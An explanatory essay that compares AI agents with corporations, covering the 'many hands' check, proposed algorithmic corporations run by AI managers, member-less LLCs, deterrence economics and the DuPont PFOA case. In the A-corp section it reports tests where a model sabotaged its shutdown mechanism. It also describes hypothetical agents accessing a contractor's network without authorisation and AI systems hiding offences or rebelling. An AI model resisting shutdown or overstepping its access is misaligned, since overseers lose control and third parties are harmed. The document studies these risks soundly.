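Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, treats people's reluctance to cooperate with power grabs as a safeguard that Claude should copy. People who tried to seize power illegitimately have needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and citizens, and replacing those people with advanced AI could remove that check. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, even if Anthropic asks.

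Copies of a model are not quite the same safeguard as separate people. Suppose a fraud needs the cooperation of 20 employees, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 go along is about 12%. If 20 copies of one AI model do the work instead, they will tend to make the same decision, so the chance may stay close to 90%. The similarity helps when the model is reliable, because a firm that wants to commit fraud can't find a less scrupulous copy.

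Whether an AI agent refuses an order also depends on its developer. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the California Law Review, objects that Anthropic's constitution does not govern the version of Claude supplied to the US Department of Defense. In February 2026 the department demanded access to Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused, keeping limits that included a ban on fully autonomous weapons. In that case the people who ran the company provided the check. An employer can't have human staff made without consciences, although it can look for people who seldom act on theirs.

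### How weak a guarantee human staff are

People have often failed to refuse to take part in harm. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum describes states and corporations as entities that have "already literally enslaved and murdered millions of people throughout history". These states and corporations all relied on human staff. The German chemical company IG Farben relied on engineers, accountants and managers when it built a factory beside Auschwitz and used prisoners from the camp as forced labour.

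This does not quite rebut Arbital, whose much narrower example is that even tobacco companies consist entirely of people who might balk at being turned into paperclips. Employees have a strong reason to resist a plan that would kill them too, but much less reason to resist one that harms strangers, so human staff are better protection against extinction than against atrocity. Even the protection against extinction is imperfect, since governments found plenty of people to build and guard nuclear arsenals whose use could have killed those people's own families.

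### Companies that run on AI

Miles assumed, for simplicity, that companies don't use AI systems, because otherwise the comparison becomes circular. That assumption no longer fits. International Business Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026) describes entrepreneurs who build businesses with teams of AI agents instead of employees, using them for tasks from answering sales emails to monitoring finances. *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026) reports that the startup Skyfall AI planned to spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail business and have its own AI take over pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, with less and less human involvement.

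Each task that moves from an employee to an agent makes the company a little more like the AI systems in Arbital's comparison. The company may react faster and find strategies its managers would have missed, but it has one fewer person who might object. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which an imaginary founder staffs a company entirely with AI agents and leaves them unsupervised. One agent starts its market research by scraping websites and collecting whatever corporate material it can get. No employee asks whether that is legal, and it may be hard to hold the founder liable for what the agents do on their own.

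### If the objection is right

If this objection is right, the history of corporate discipline shows how to discipline organisations of people, but it is little guide to agents without people in them. A fine changes a company because somebody who works there fears for a bonus, a job or a good name, and orders a new procedure. Without that person, the history of fines gives no reason to expect the same result.

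This objection would weaken both the hopeful and the pessimistic readings of the analogy. Arbital rejects the claim that superintelligences are no more dangerous than companies, since having a precedent doesn't make something harmless. It also regards the claim that corporations are the real danger as changing the subject, unless the speaker has already shown that superintelligence is harmless or sufficiently unlikely.

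Some existing law would also need to change. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that large numbers of sophisticated agents could learn to get around the safeguards that stop people and firms from manipulating financial markets, and that legal concepts such as criminal intent don't apply straightforwardly to AI systems.

The corporate record would remain good evidence about the companies that develop and use AI agents, as long as people still run them. A freight firm with 500 employees and ten agents is much like the companies in that record, but a founder with 500 agents and no employees is not. The fairest test of the objection would compare how often the two kinds of firm break the law when they face the same temptations and penalties, but firms run almost entirely by agents are still too new for that.

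## Proposals to give AI agents the legal form of a company

If a firm with one founder, 500 AI agents and no employees breaks the law, a court has hardly anyone to punish. Some legal scholars would give the agents themselves something to lose. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new kind of company that people would own and AI systems would run.

The law already treats companies and some temples as persons, so there is some precedent for treating an AI system as one. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) describes legal personhood as a bundle of rights, duties and liabilities that lawmakers can combine differently for different purposes. A state could therefore let an AI system own property and face lawsuits without giving it people's other rights. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), no state has yet made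 an AI system a legal person.

### Working out which AI did it

Arbel and colleagues begin with a hypothetical crime. A woman accepts her AI assistant's offer to speed up her home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends cheap open-source agents to test nearby access points. Three months later the FBI comes to her door because her network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that authorised the connection.

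Investigating such a case requires two kinds of identification. Thin identity ties an AI agent's act to a human who may be held responsible for it. Thick identity identifies the agent itself as a lasting unit with stable, coherent goals that a penalty can frustrate.

Arbel and colleagues argue that thin identity isn't enough, because the human may be abroad, dead or too poor to pay, or may have taken every reasonable precaution. They imagine a Walmart employee who murders people under a legal system that can punish only Walmart. Walmart can't watch every employee all the time, but the employee can prevent the murders by not committing them. Similarly, people use AI agents so that they don't have to check every step.

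The paper uses identical twins, Anna and Betty, to show why a penalty also needs thick identity. If everyone blames Anna for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If instead each twin is happy as long as either of them gets her way, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her own property before a court can seize it. So the court has to know whether it is dealing with two agents or, in effect, one.

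AI agents make this much harder, since they can copy themselves, merge, and combine models from several companies. In tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt said the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models treat the survival of a copy as partly their own survival. But a court couldn't tell from these tests which copies to treat as one agent.

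### How an A-corp would work

The proposed company, an "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, would be a legal person with its own assets, like an ordinary company. AI managers would run it. Its human owners would have to disclose their identities, and a sale of the A-corp would take effect only once it was publicly recorded.

The managers would control the A-corp through a private key, a secret code that lets only its holder make digital signatures, which anyone can check. Every binding act would need a certificate based on that key. The managers could also issue tokens with narrower powers. One agent might be allowed to inspect network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100. A bank would check the token against a public registry, much as a browser checks a website's certificate. The bank would not need to know how many AI systems were involved, or whether today's agent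 was the same as yesterday's. If something went wrong, investigators could trace the signature through the tokens to the A-corp and its owners.

The rule for attributing acts to an A-corp is stricter than the one for ordinary companies. A company can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee acted outside the scope of their job, but an A-corp could never blame one of its agents, because the law would not recognise any agent inside it.

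An AI agent could also avoid the rule by acting without a certificate. Arbel and colleagues expect many businesses to insist on certificates, since they will want someone to sue, but don't think market pressure will be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle never chose to deal with it. Some agents will forge credentials, some customers will prefer anonymity, and some businesses will prefer not to ask. Arbel and colleagues therefore think the law should eventually require AI agents to use registered A-corps for public-facing acts, and should penalise businesses that fail to check.

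Owners would normally have limited liability, but courts could still hold them personally liable if they underfunded the A-corp, mixed its funds with their own or ordered the wrongdoing. Arbel and colleagues argue that punishing an owner who could not have prevented the harm would deter nothing, and that limited liability would encourage people to use A-corps. They would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was necessary.

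### Why AI managers might obey the law

The authors expect A-corps to obey the law even if none of the AI systems inside them cares about it. Their argument rests on what they call the resource constraint thesis:

1. Whatever an AI agent's goal, it needs resources to pursue it, above all the computing power it runs on.
2. The A-corp owns those resources, and whoever holds its key controls them.
3. A keyholder will therefore share wide powers only with AI systems that have the same goals.
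4. A-corps that share power carelessly will waste their assets and fail, so the survivors will tend to behave like single agents with coherent goals.
5. Courts that award damages take resources away, so the managers will avoid harm that costs the A-corp more than it brings in.

For example, one copy of a model might have instructions to book a flight to Istanbul and another to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the key, it may let the other copy research taxis to the airport but not buy tickets. It can give the other copy more powers if it learns that their goals match. Human founders similarly choose partners who share their aims, but don't require this of the stock clerks they hire.

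The argument better explains why an A-corp might become coherent than why it would obey the law. Failure removes A-corps that run out of money, but an A-corp loses no money by breaking the law if it isn't caught. If courts miss most offences, competition could favour the A-corps that are best at hiding them.

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, an earlier paper by Salib and Goldstein, explains why an AI system needs something to lose. Threatening to punish a system does not deter it if it already expects people to switch it off because its goals differ from theirs. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property and make contracts, as companies can, so that peaceful trade becomes worth more to them than conflict. They concede that no court could enforce a mutual promise not to destroy each other, since nobody would be left to sue after a breach. Safety would have to come from many small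 bargains, each giving both sides more to lose.

### A small tort and a large one

A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence, for which a victim can claim damages. Suppose an A-corp with $1 million in assets distributes medicines. Its managers could sell a mislabelled batch, which would earn $150,000 and do $200,000 of harm, or a contaminated batch, which would earn $5 million and do $50 million of harm. In either case, the victims would have an 80% chance of winning full damages.

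| | Mislabelled batch | Contaminated batch |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | $150,000 | $5 million |
| Harm to victims | $200,000 | $50 million |
| Expected damages if the A-corp could pay in full | $160,000 | $40 million |
| Expected assets after the sale | $990,000 | $1.2 million |
| Assets if the managers refuse | $1 million | $1 million |

The managers would refuse to sell the mislabelled batch because they would expect to lose $10,000 on it. Arbel and colleagues want this result, and it doesn't require the managers to care about patients. But the managers would sell the contaminated batch. Courts could take no more than the $6 million that the A-corp would hold after the sale, so a 20% chance of keeping it all is worth $1.2 million. If the managers could spend the profit on their goals before the judgment, a profit of just over $800,000 would be enough to make the sale worthwhile.

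This is the problem of the judgment-proof firm. The managers would also lose the A-corp's reputation and future earnings, so it would take a larger profit to tempt them. But those losses don't grow with the harm, so a batch that did $5 billion of damage would cost the A-corp no more than one that did $50 million. A human manager might refuse anyway, out of conscience or fear of prison.

Arbel and colleagues expect some customers to refuse to deal with A-corps that look too poor to pay. Hospitals might refuse, but patients usually can't. Requiring A-corps to carry insurance or hold a minimum level of assets would make them pay for more of the harm they cause, although no realistic sum would cover a catastrophe. Arbel and colleagues mention "catastrophic one-shot harms" as a challenge they will address, but these are not among the three objections they answer.

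### The authors' three objections and replies

Arbel and colleagues argue that legal penalties could work on AI agents even if the agents lack the fear and pain that make penalties work on humans. Their proposal assumes only that an agent behaves as if it pursues goals and changes course when incentives change. Even *E. coli* bacteria do this when they swim towards nutrients and away from toxins. To persuade sceptics who think the proposal treats machines as people, they built an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties.

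Blycha and colleagues write that a sanction after the event has no demonstrated effect on an AI agent's next act, partly because developers don't systematically retrain models on the legal consequences of the models' actions. An A-corp manager might not need retraining, since it could see a judgment reduce its account balance. The simulation gives some reason to expect that the manager would respond, but a model that responds to penalties described in a game may not respond to a lawsuit that arrives two years later.

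Other critics worry that an AI system might behave well until it is powerful enough to turn against humans and pursue its real goals, and that an A-corp would help it accumulate money in the meantime. Proponents reply that such a system would seek resources anyway, and that courts can more easily see and confiscate assets in a registered company. They add that a system with a steady income has less to gain from rebelling, and that other A-corps that profit from trade would have a reason to help stop it. An escaped copy without an A-corp would also struggle to buy computing power.

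That last reply depends on computing power staying under the control of sellers who obey the law. Blycha and colleagues cite an October 2026 report from Anthropic that AI models may be able to replicate themselves without access to a data centre. A system that could do this would depend less on such sellers. The hope that A-corps would restrain one another also assumes that their goals differ, but many might run on the same few models.

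The third objection is that successful A-corps would grow rich and leave people with little economic power. Arbel and colleagues answer that somebody will receive the profits of automation anyway, perhaps a handful of AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. Voters could also ban AI from critical sectors or tie an A-corp's permitted size to its record. This reply assumes that wealthy A-corps would not capture the politicians who write those rules.

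### Whether the company form works without people

Chesterman thinks the comparison with companies fails because a company's decisions trace back to humans, while an AI system may be opaque even to the people who built it. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should compensate the people it injures, which would be meaningless if the car owned nothing. He would rather make code traceable, impose strict duties of oversight and require financial security to cover possible harm.

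The A-corp answers part of this objection because it has assets and registered human owners. Chesterman accepts that company structures for AI might be useful if any limit on liability were transparent. But an owner could still run a risky business through an A-corp with few assets, and courts would have to decide when it had too few, as they already do for ordinary companies.

Blycha and colleagues describe legal discipline as a loop in which a person learns the law, acts, suffers the consequences and behaves differently next time. In a company, the staff go through this loop. An AI agent doesn't complete it, because the agent acts at machine speed and the penalty reaches somebody else much later. Arbel and colleagues would complete the loop using the A-corp's bank balance. Blycha and colleagues would use a registry to link each agent to a legally responsible person, and would check the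 agent's actions against legal rules as it works.

Companies have already tried to avoid liability by blaming their software. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal called the argument "remarkable" and held the airline responsible. *Operational Agency* (2026) would build on this approach by keeping AI systems as property and using evidence of how a system operates to establish the fault of the people behind it. That keeps pressure on humans, but it doesn't address the case that worries Arbel and colleagues, in which an agent does harm even though the humans were careful.

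### Companies that nobody controls

American law may already let software run a company without any people in it. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes how to do this with a limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible form of business whose members set its rules in an operating agreement:

1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement that commits the LLC to whatever a particular software system decides.
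3. The founder transfers the system's equipment and intellectual property to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves, and the LLC carries on with no members.

The software does not have to be very intelligent, but it would need a way to hire a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit can lose by default. Matthew Scherer objects that courts would not let an LLC continue after its only member left. Bayern replies that the founder could create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then leave both. He adds that one state's approval would probably be enough, since other states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the state where it was formed. The company would still have to obey regulations, and a state could seek to dissolve it.

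LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, doubts that an LLC can last without members but accepts that the two-company version could work. He finds the prospect alarming. He expects companies run by algorithms to have their greatest advantage over human-run companies in crime, because they are harder to catch and "impossible to punish".

He also doubts that governments could stop them. A company can incorporate almost anywhere, do business almost anywhere else, and still be governed by the company law of the place where it was formed. Governments earn money from incorporations, which supplied more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in 2005, so they compete to offer lighter rules. Owners can also hide their identities. Researchers led by J.C. Sharman sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 firms in 181 countries that set up companies for clients. Almost half did not ask for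 proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents.

LoPucki listed four changes that would be needed: direct regulation of advanced AI, a ban on algorithms controlling companies, disclosure of every company's real owners, and international tracing of money in real time. He thought they would be difficult or impossible to make in time. The history of owner disclosure supports his doubts. Congress passed a disclosure law in 2021, after he wrote, but the Treasury Department has since exempted companies formed in the United States.

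Arbel and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same flexible company law. They think a registered form with known owners would help prevent crime, and that a large country could enforce it by controlling access to its markets and to computing power. But LoPucki observes that a company run by an algorithm might look almost the same as one run by people. An AI system that meant to break the law could avoid the A-corp registry by controlling an ordinary LLC through a hired human representative. The registry would therefore also need reliable checks on who or what runs ordinary companies.

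### The questions that divide these positions

The disagreements about A-corps, like those about the hopeful and pessimistic readings of corporate history, come down to five questions:

- Do penalties and markets change conduct? Arbel and colleagues need damages to change what AI managers do, while LoPucki thinks that algorithms can't be punished in any meaningful way. The medicine example suggests that the answer may depend on the size of the harm.
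- Can outsiders see what is hidden? A registry records who signed a transaction but not whether the medicine was contaminated, and economists have estimated that most corporate fraud goes undetected.
- Do regulators stay independent? Officials would have to run the registry, check the owners and close down A-corps that broke the rules, including rich ones that lobbied against them.
- What makes reform last? A disclosure rule that one government adopts and the next one abandons would give little protection against agents that operate for decades.
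- How much of this depends on human insiders? If the restraint on companies comes mainly from their employees, an A-corp could copy the legal form without inheriting it.

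## When breaking the law pays: expected penalties and the DuPont case

In the medicine example, the A-corp turned down the mislabelled batch because victims had an 80% chance of winning damages, but the example left out the years a lawsuit takes. Companies that break the law often face a lower chance of a penalty and a longer wait before it comes. A formula gives the point at which a penalty becomes too unlikely or too distant to deter.

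### The deterrence condition

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to be better off than if they had spent their time and money on something else. Someone who gains Y from an offence and pays a fine f with probability p has an expected utility, or average level of satisfaction, of

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

A firm that counts only money and doesn't mind risk values each dollar equally, so the expression reduces to Y − pf, and the offence pays whenever Y is larger than pf. The firm can also invest the money until the fine falls due. If G is the gain, S the sanction, r the yearly interest rate and t the number of years before payment, breaking the law pays when

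G > p × S / (1 + r)^t

Suppose a violation earns a firm $10 million now, and the chance of punishment is 5%. A fine of $50 million costs the firm $2.5 million on average. Doubling the fine raises the expected cost to $5 million, so the violation is still profitable. The fine has to exceed $200 million to deter the firm. If the case also takes 20 years and the firm earns 8% a year on its money, the fine has to exceed $930 million. Scaling fines to the size of the firm would make them larger but would not change the chance of punishment or the delay.

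Becker's version, which had no delay, led him to a surprising policy. For offenders who are indifferent to risk, halving the chance of punishment and doubling the fine leaves the incentive unchanged. Police and courts cost money, while fines cost very little to collect, so the cheapest policy is to catch very few offenders and fine them enormous amounts. He saw that juries might balk at such punishments. The case of the chemical company DuPont suggests further reasons why the policy works badly on firms.

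### What DuPont knew in 1984

From 1951, DuPont used the chemical PFOA, or C8, to make the non-stick coating Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of PFOA into the Ohio River, unmarked landfills and the air. Shapira and Zingales reconstructed the company's decisions from thousands of internal documents that came out in litigation.

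By the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s, the company knew that the chemical doesn't break down in the environment and builds up in human blood. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported that the fetuses of exposed rats had developed eye defects. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven women who had worked with PFOA while pregnant, and two had defects of the eyes and nostrils. The company moved its female workers out of the unit but didn't tell the authorities or the people living nearby.

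In 1984, employees quietly collected tap water around the plant, and several samples contained PFOA. That May, the heads of nine business units met scientists and lawyers at headquarters to choose between three options:

1. stop using PFOA;
2. keep using it, but build an incinerator to cut the emissions;
3. keep using it and do nothing about the emissions.

The executives feared that the first option would endanger profits of $100 million to $200 million a year. A memo on the meeting, which Shapira and Zingales quote in a 2017 working paper, predicted that the legal and medical departments would favour "total elimination", and added that "they have no incentive to take any other position". The company chose the third option and later more than doubled production.

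The documents don't show executives deciding to poison anyone. The memo recorded a consensus that PFOA "does not pose a health hazard at low level chronic exposure", but it left out important findings. It discussed safe exposure levels for employees but not for the people drinking the water. DuPont had good reason to doubt the consensus, since low doses of a chemical that stays in the body add up.

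### Pricing the three options

Shapira and Zingales compared the options in 1984 dollars. They valued the profits from PFOA at about $1.1 billion and its harm to health at $369 million. The harm estimate is deliberately low because it covers only six diseases among 70,000 local people and leaves out environmental damage. On these figures, society might have been better off with Teflon than without it, but that comparison is irrelevant because DuPont could have built the incinerator. The memo put its cost at $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, which they convert to a total of $18.8 million, about a twentieth of the estimated harm.

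DuPont told a jury in 2017 that it had rejected incineration because it feared releasing a different toxic chemical. According to Shapira and Zingales, DuPont had listed cost as a reason in company documents from the time, which also included detailed designs for preventing such a release.

A profit-maximising firm cared about how much it would pay for the harm. The table lists the sanctions with known amounts, each discounted to 1984 at 9.8% a year, the interest rate on short-term US government debt that Shapira and Zingales used.

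| Year | Sanction | Amount | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | State fine | $0.2 million | under $0.1 million |
| 2005 | Settlement over drinking water | $107 million | $15 million |
| 2005 | Health study and medical monitoring | $350 million | $49 million |
| 2005 | Federal settlement for withholding information | $16.5 million | $2 million |
| 2017 | Settlement of about 3,500 lawsuits | $670 million | $31 million |
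| | Total | $1,144 million | $97 million |

Shapira and Zingales round the total to $100 million. They also say that $1 billion in 2017 was worth $100 million in 1984, but this is a loose summary because it implies an interest rate of only 7.2%. At 9.8%, $1 billion paid in 2017 would have been worth about $46 million in 1984. The true total is higher than that because DuPont owed over $470 million of the money in 2005.

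If the incinerator cost $18.8 million and would have saved DuPont $100 million in sanctions, it was worth building only if the chance of having to pay exceeded about 19%. Stopping production was a much worse deal for shareholders, because the $1.1 billion in lost profits would have far exceeded the sanctions even if DuPont had been certain to pay them.

Different assumptions would raise or lower the 19% threshold. The $18.8 million is the cost of running the incinerator forever. Running it only until 2013, when DuPont gave up PFOA, would have cost about $15 million, which lowers the threshold to 15%. Shapira and Zingales also assumed no damage to DuPont's reputation, and a further $100 million in lost business would have halved the threshold. But the plant had been releasing PFOA since 1951, so some lawsuits would have come even with an incinerator. If the incinerator could have averted only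 half of the sanctions, polluting would have been profitable at any chance of punishment below about 38%.

### How likely punishment looked

Nobody knows what odds DuPont's managers gave of the company having to pay. Shapira and Zingales infer that those odds were low, because it took four unlikely events to make the company pay.

The first was the choice of lawyer. The Tennants, a farming family whose cattle died after drinking from a creek near a DuPont landfill, found Robert Bilott through a family connection. He usually defended chemical companies, so he knew how to spot one passing reference to PFOA in tens of thousands of documents, and his firm paid him a salary through almost 20 years of litigation. The second was a set of candid emails from a DuPont lawyer, who didn't realise they were still stored on the company's servers. The third was a ruling by West Virginia's highest court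 that people exposed to a toxic substance could claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. Most states still don't allow this. The last was Bilott's decision to spend $70 million from an earlier settlement on research, paying residents $400 each to give blood and answer questions. About 65,000 people took part. An independent panel used the data to link PFOA to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer, and its findings led to the $670 million settlement.

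If each event had a 50% chance and they were independent, the chance of all four was 6.25%, well under the threshold. One weakness of this argument is that almost any sequence of events looks improbable once someone lists each step. The secret could have come out in other ways. A 3M employee had already reported concerns about PFOA to the regulator, and Bilott first learned of the chemical because 3M then announced a plan to phase it out. The four events also weren't fully independent, since two of them depended heavily on the same lawyer.

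DuPont also did not need to lose on all four events to pay heavily. The first three were enough to bring about the 2005 settlements, which account for two-thirds of the sanctions' value in 1984. If each event had a 50% chance, the expected sanction would be about $10 million, still well below the cost of the incinerator. At 60% each, it would be about $18 million, and the gamble would roughly break even. So the conclusion is plausible, but it depends on odds that Shapira and Zingales had to guess.

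There is better evidence from the chemical industry as a whole. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered companies a limited amnesty for risks they had failed to report. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined. A manager in 1984 could reasonably have believed that most companies kept such information to themselves and got away with it.

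### Why litigation, regulation and reputation failed together

Lawsuits, regulators and reputation can all discipline a company, but they can't make up for one another when they fail for the same reason. With PFOA, all three depended on the same information, and for decades DuPont and 3M were almost the only ones who had it.

Residents couldn't sue over a chemical they had never heard of, and a cancer that appears 20 years after exposure is hard to trace to its cause. DuPont also tried to leave little evidence. A company lawyer ran workshops on what not to write down about PFOA. In 1991, when scientists asked for money to study the chemical further, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". In 1994, executives who received a memo on PFOA's effects had to return their numbered copies for shredding.

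Regulators depended on what companies told them. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont helped to shape, exempted chemicals already in use from testing unless the EPA had evidence of a substantial risk. Usually only the manufacturer could supply that evidence, and it had a strong incentive not to look for it. DuPont reported PFOA under several names, which made it harder for officials to connect the reports. Its own guideline for community exposure was one part per billion. After test results near the plant exceeded that guideline, the company raised it to 150 parts per billion. DuPont also hired former regulators to deal with their old colleagues.

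Reputational damage came too late to matter to the people who had made the decision. Critical national coverage began in 2003, by which time 19 of the 29 people who had sat on the board in 1984 had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales searched news databases for the executives who had sent or received the internal documents, and found that only the chief medical officer appeared in coverage of the scandal. The local press depended on DuPont's advertising, and some local outlets attacked the plaintiffs. The Tennants' church shunned them. In 2015 DuPont moved the business into a separate company, Chemours, and began referring reporters' questions to it.

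Once Bilott had the documents, the dependence on shared information worked against DuPont. He sent them to the EPA, and reporters used them in stories that brought more victims forward. DuPont settled with the Tennants in 2001 for an undisclosed sum, which would have ended most such cases. But DuPont failed to stop Bilott from sharing what he had found, and he went on to lead a class action over the area's drinking water.

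### Bigger fines and faster ones

If the chance of punishment was 6.25%, the sanctions would have had to be worth $300 million in 1984 for the expected sanction to match the cost of the incinerator. A single payment in 2017 would have had to be about $6.6 billion. A legislature could allow penalties of that size, but Shapira and Zingales doubt that it would solve the problem. Larger penalties give a company more reason to hide what it knows, so the chance of punishment may fall as the penalty rises. Juries don't set punitive damages by dividing the harm by the odds of detection. In the PFOA trials, the plaintiffs' only expert on punitive damages testified about how much money DuPont made per minute. A company also can't pay more than it has. In a blog post about the paper, Shapira and Zingales add that bankrupting the few companies caught could weaken political support for environmental protection.

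Faster punishment looks more promising. Had every payment come ten years sooner, the sanctions would have been worth $255 million in 1984, and the threshold would have dropped from 19% to 7.4%. To get the same effect from size alone, courts and regulators would have had to collect about $2.9 billion instead of $1.1 billion. Payments 20 years sooner would have been worth about $650 million, for a threshold of 2.9%. (Shapira and Zingales give $746 million and 2.5%, which is too high for their interest rate.)

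DuPont caused much of the delay. About 16 years passed between the first public information about PFOA and the largest settlement, and the company spent many of them on motions, appeals and internal investigations. Courts could make this unprofitable by adding compound interest to the damages at the company's own rate. The sanction would then grow as fast as the money set aside to pay it, and t would drop out of the formula. Most courts award simple interest, if any. Over 33 years at 9.8%, $1 million grows to $4.2 million with simple interest and $21.9 million with compound interest. Even compound interest would normally run only from the date of the injury, so it couldn't make up for the years a disease takes to appear.

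### Evidence from other chemical plants

DuPont is a single case, and Shapira and Zingales chose it because a wealthy, respected company seemed unlikely to behave this way. The case shows how discipline can fail but not how often. They also know about it because DuPont eventually paid. Companies that polluted and never paid left no court files, and neither did companies that built incinerators instead of polluting.

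Earnhart and Friesen (2014), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, studied 508 large American chemical plants between 1995 and 2001. Each plant had a permit limiting its discharges into rivers and had to report them. They estimated how discharges responded to the chance and size of federal sanctions. Where enforcement was strong, raising either one reduced pollution, and raising the chance had the larger effect. Where enforcement was weak, raising either one was followed by more pollution.

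Becker's condition can't account for the second result, because a higher expected fine should never make an offence more attractive. Earnhart and Friesen suggest that managers also comply because they want to obey the law or cooperate with officials, and that a small penalty weakens this motive more than it deters them. They inferred this explanation from the pattern, without observing anyone's motives.

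### A fine that became a price

The best-known evidence that a fine can backfire comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay behind when a parent was late. At the start of the fifth week, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child, then about $2.70, for arriving ten or more minutes late. They dropped it without explanation at the start of week 17.

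| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine changed what parents believed about the penalty for lateness. The contract didn't mention lateness, so a parent who was often late might have worried that the centre would eventually expel the child. From the fine, parents could infer that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. Another explanation is that parents had felt guilty about imposing on the teacher, and the fine let them see her extra time as a service they could buy. The fine was also cheap, at about the price of a babysitter for half an hour or a little more. The money went to the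 centre's owner, not to the teacher who stayed late.

Other researchers haven't reproduced the result in surveys. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, described a similar day-care centre to people recruited online and asked how they would behave. Participants expected to be late less when there was a fine, and their moral view of lateness didn't shift as the guilt explanation predicts. People's predictions about an imaginary day-care centre are weaker evidence than what parents in Haifa did, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat the backfire as a general rule. Gneezy and Rustichini didn't claim it was one, and they thought it easy to imagine that a very large fine would have stopped lateness altogether.

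The parents in that study also differed from companies because their offence was trivial and they were certain to be caught if they came late. A company that cares only about money has no guilt for a fine to remove, so it would treat any fine as a price from the start. The guilt explanation could still apply to the managers and staff who decide whether to comply, and it resembles the one Earnhart and Friesen give for chemical plants. The information explanation could apply to the company itself, if it learned from a small first fine that regulators had nothing worse to threaten.

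Charging a price for an offence can be reasonable if the price covers the full harm. An offender who is still willing to pay then gains more than the victims lose, and the payment can compensate them. A parking charge works this way. This reasoning fails when the expected price is far below the harm. If each of Shapira and Zingales's four events had a 50% chance of happening, the expected price of releasing PFOA was about $10 million in 1984, for harm that they put at $369 million or more.

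## Repeat offending by large companies

DuPont chose to keep releasing PFOA before any court had made it pay. Companies that have already paid a large fine are a better test of deterrence, because their managers know from experience that prosecutors may catch them. If such companies often break the law again, the penalties are probably too weak or are imposed on the wrong people.

### How many companies return

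In *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, Lund and Sarin studied federal criminal cases against public companies between 2001 and 2018, and most of these cases ended in settlements. After merging cases about the same misconduct, they had 348 prosecutions of 272 companies. Prosecutors pursued 51 of those companies, about 19%, more than once. These repeat offenders accounted for 127 of the prosecutions, more than a third of the total.

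The share of prosecutions that involved a repeat offender rose from 7% in 2010 to 28% in 2011 and 50% in 2015. Part of the rise comes from having more years of records. In 2002 a company could count as a repeat offender only if prosecutors had pursued it in 2001, but by 2015 it counted if they had pursued it in any of the previous 14 years. Lund and Sarin accept this explanation for the early years but think the jump in 2011 shows a real change. That change may have been in which companies prosecutors pursued. They had seldom pursued banks before the 2008 financial crisis, but they settled with the Swiss bank UBS in 2009, 2011, 2012, 2013 and 2015.

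### Large fines on larger companies

Repeat offenders paid about twice as much per case as one-time offenders, but they were so much larger that the payments hardly mattered to them.

| Average penalty | Repeat offenders | One-time offenders |
|---|---|---|
| In 2018 dollars | $256 million | $122 million |
| As a share of assets | 0.22% | 16.84% |
| As a share of yearly revenue | 0.55% | 19.28% |
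| As a share of stock market value | 0.42% | 19.67% |

A few small companies with ruinous fines can raise an average like 16.84%, so the gap between typical companies may be narrower. Repeat offenders also paid less, relative to their size, for later offences than for their first. Lund and Sarin suggest that prosecutors may feel unable to impose fines above a certain sum. A fine of 16% of Volkswagen's assets for cheating on emissions tests would have been $81 billion.

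Whether these fines were too small depends on what a fine should be proportional to. The expected-penalty formula doesn't include the size of the firm, so the fine needed to deter a bribe that earns $10 million is the same for a small exporter as for a multinational. Lund and Sarin reply that large companies can usually do more harm. Wells Fargo, whose staff opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for, had about 70 million customers it could harm this way. Their argument applies well to consumer fraud but less well to a single bribe, and they concede that smaller companies may have committed worse crimes for their size.

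### Frequent, occasional and rare offenders

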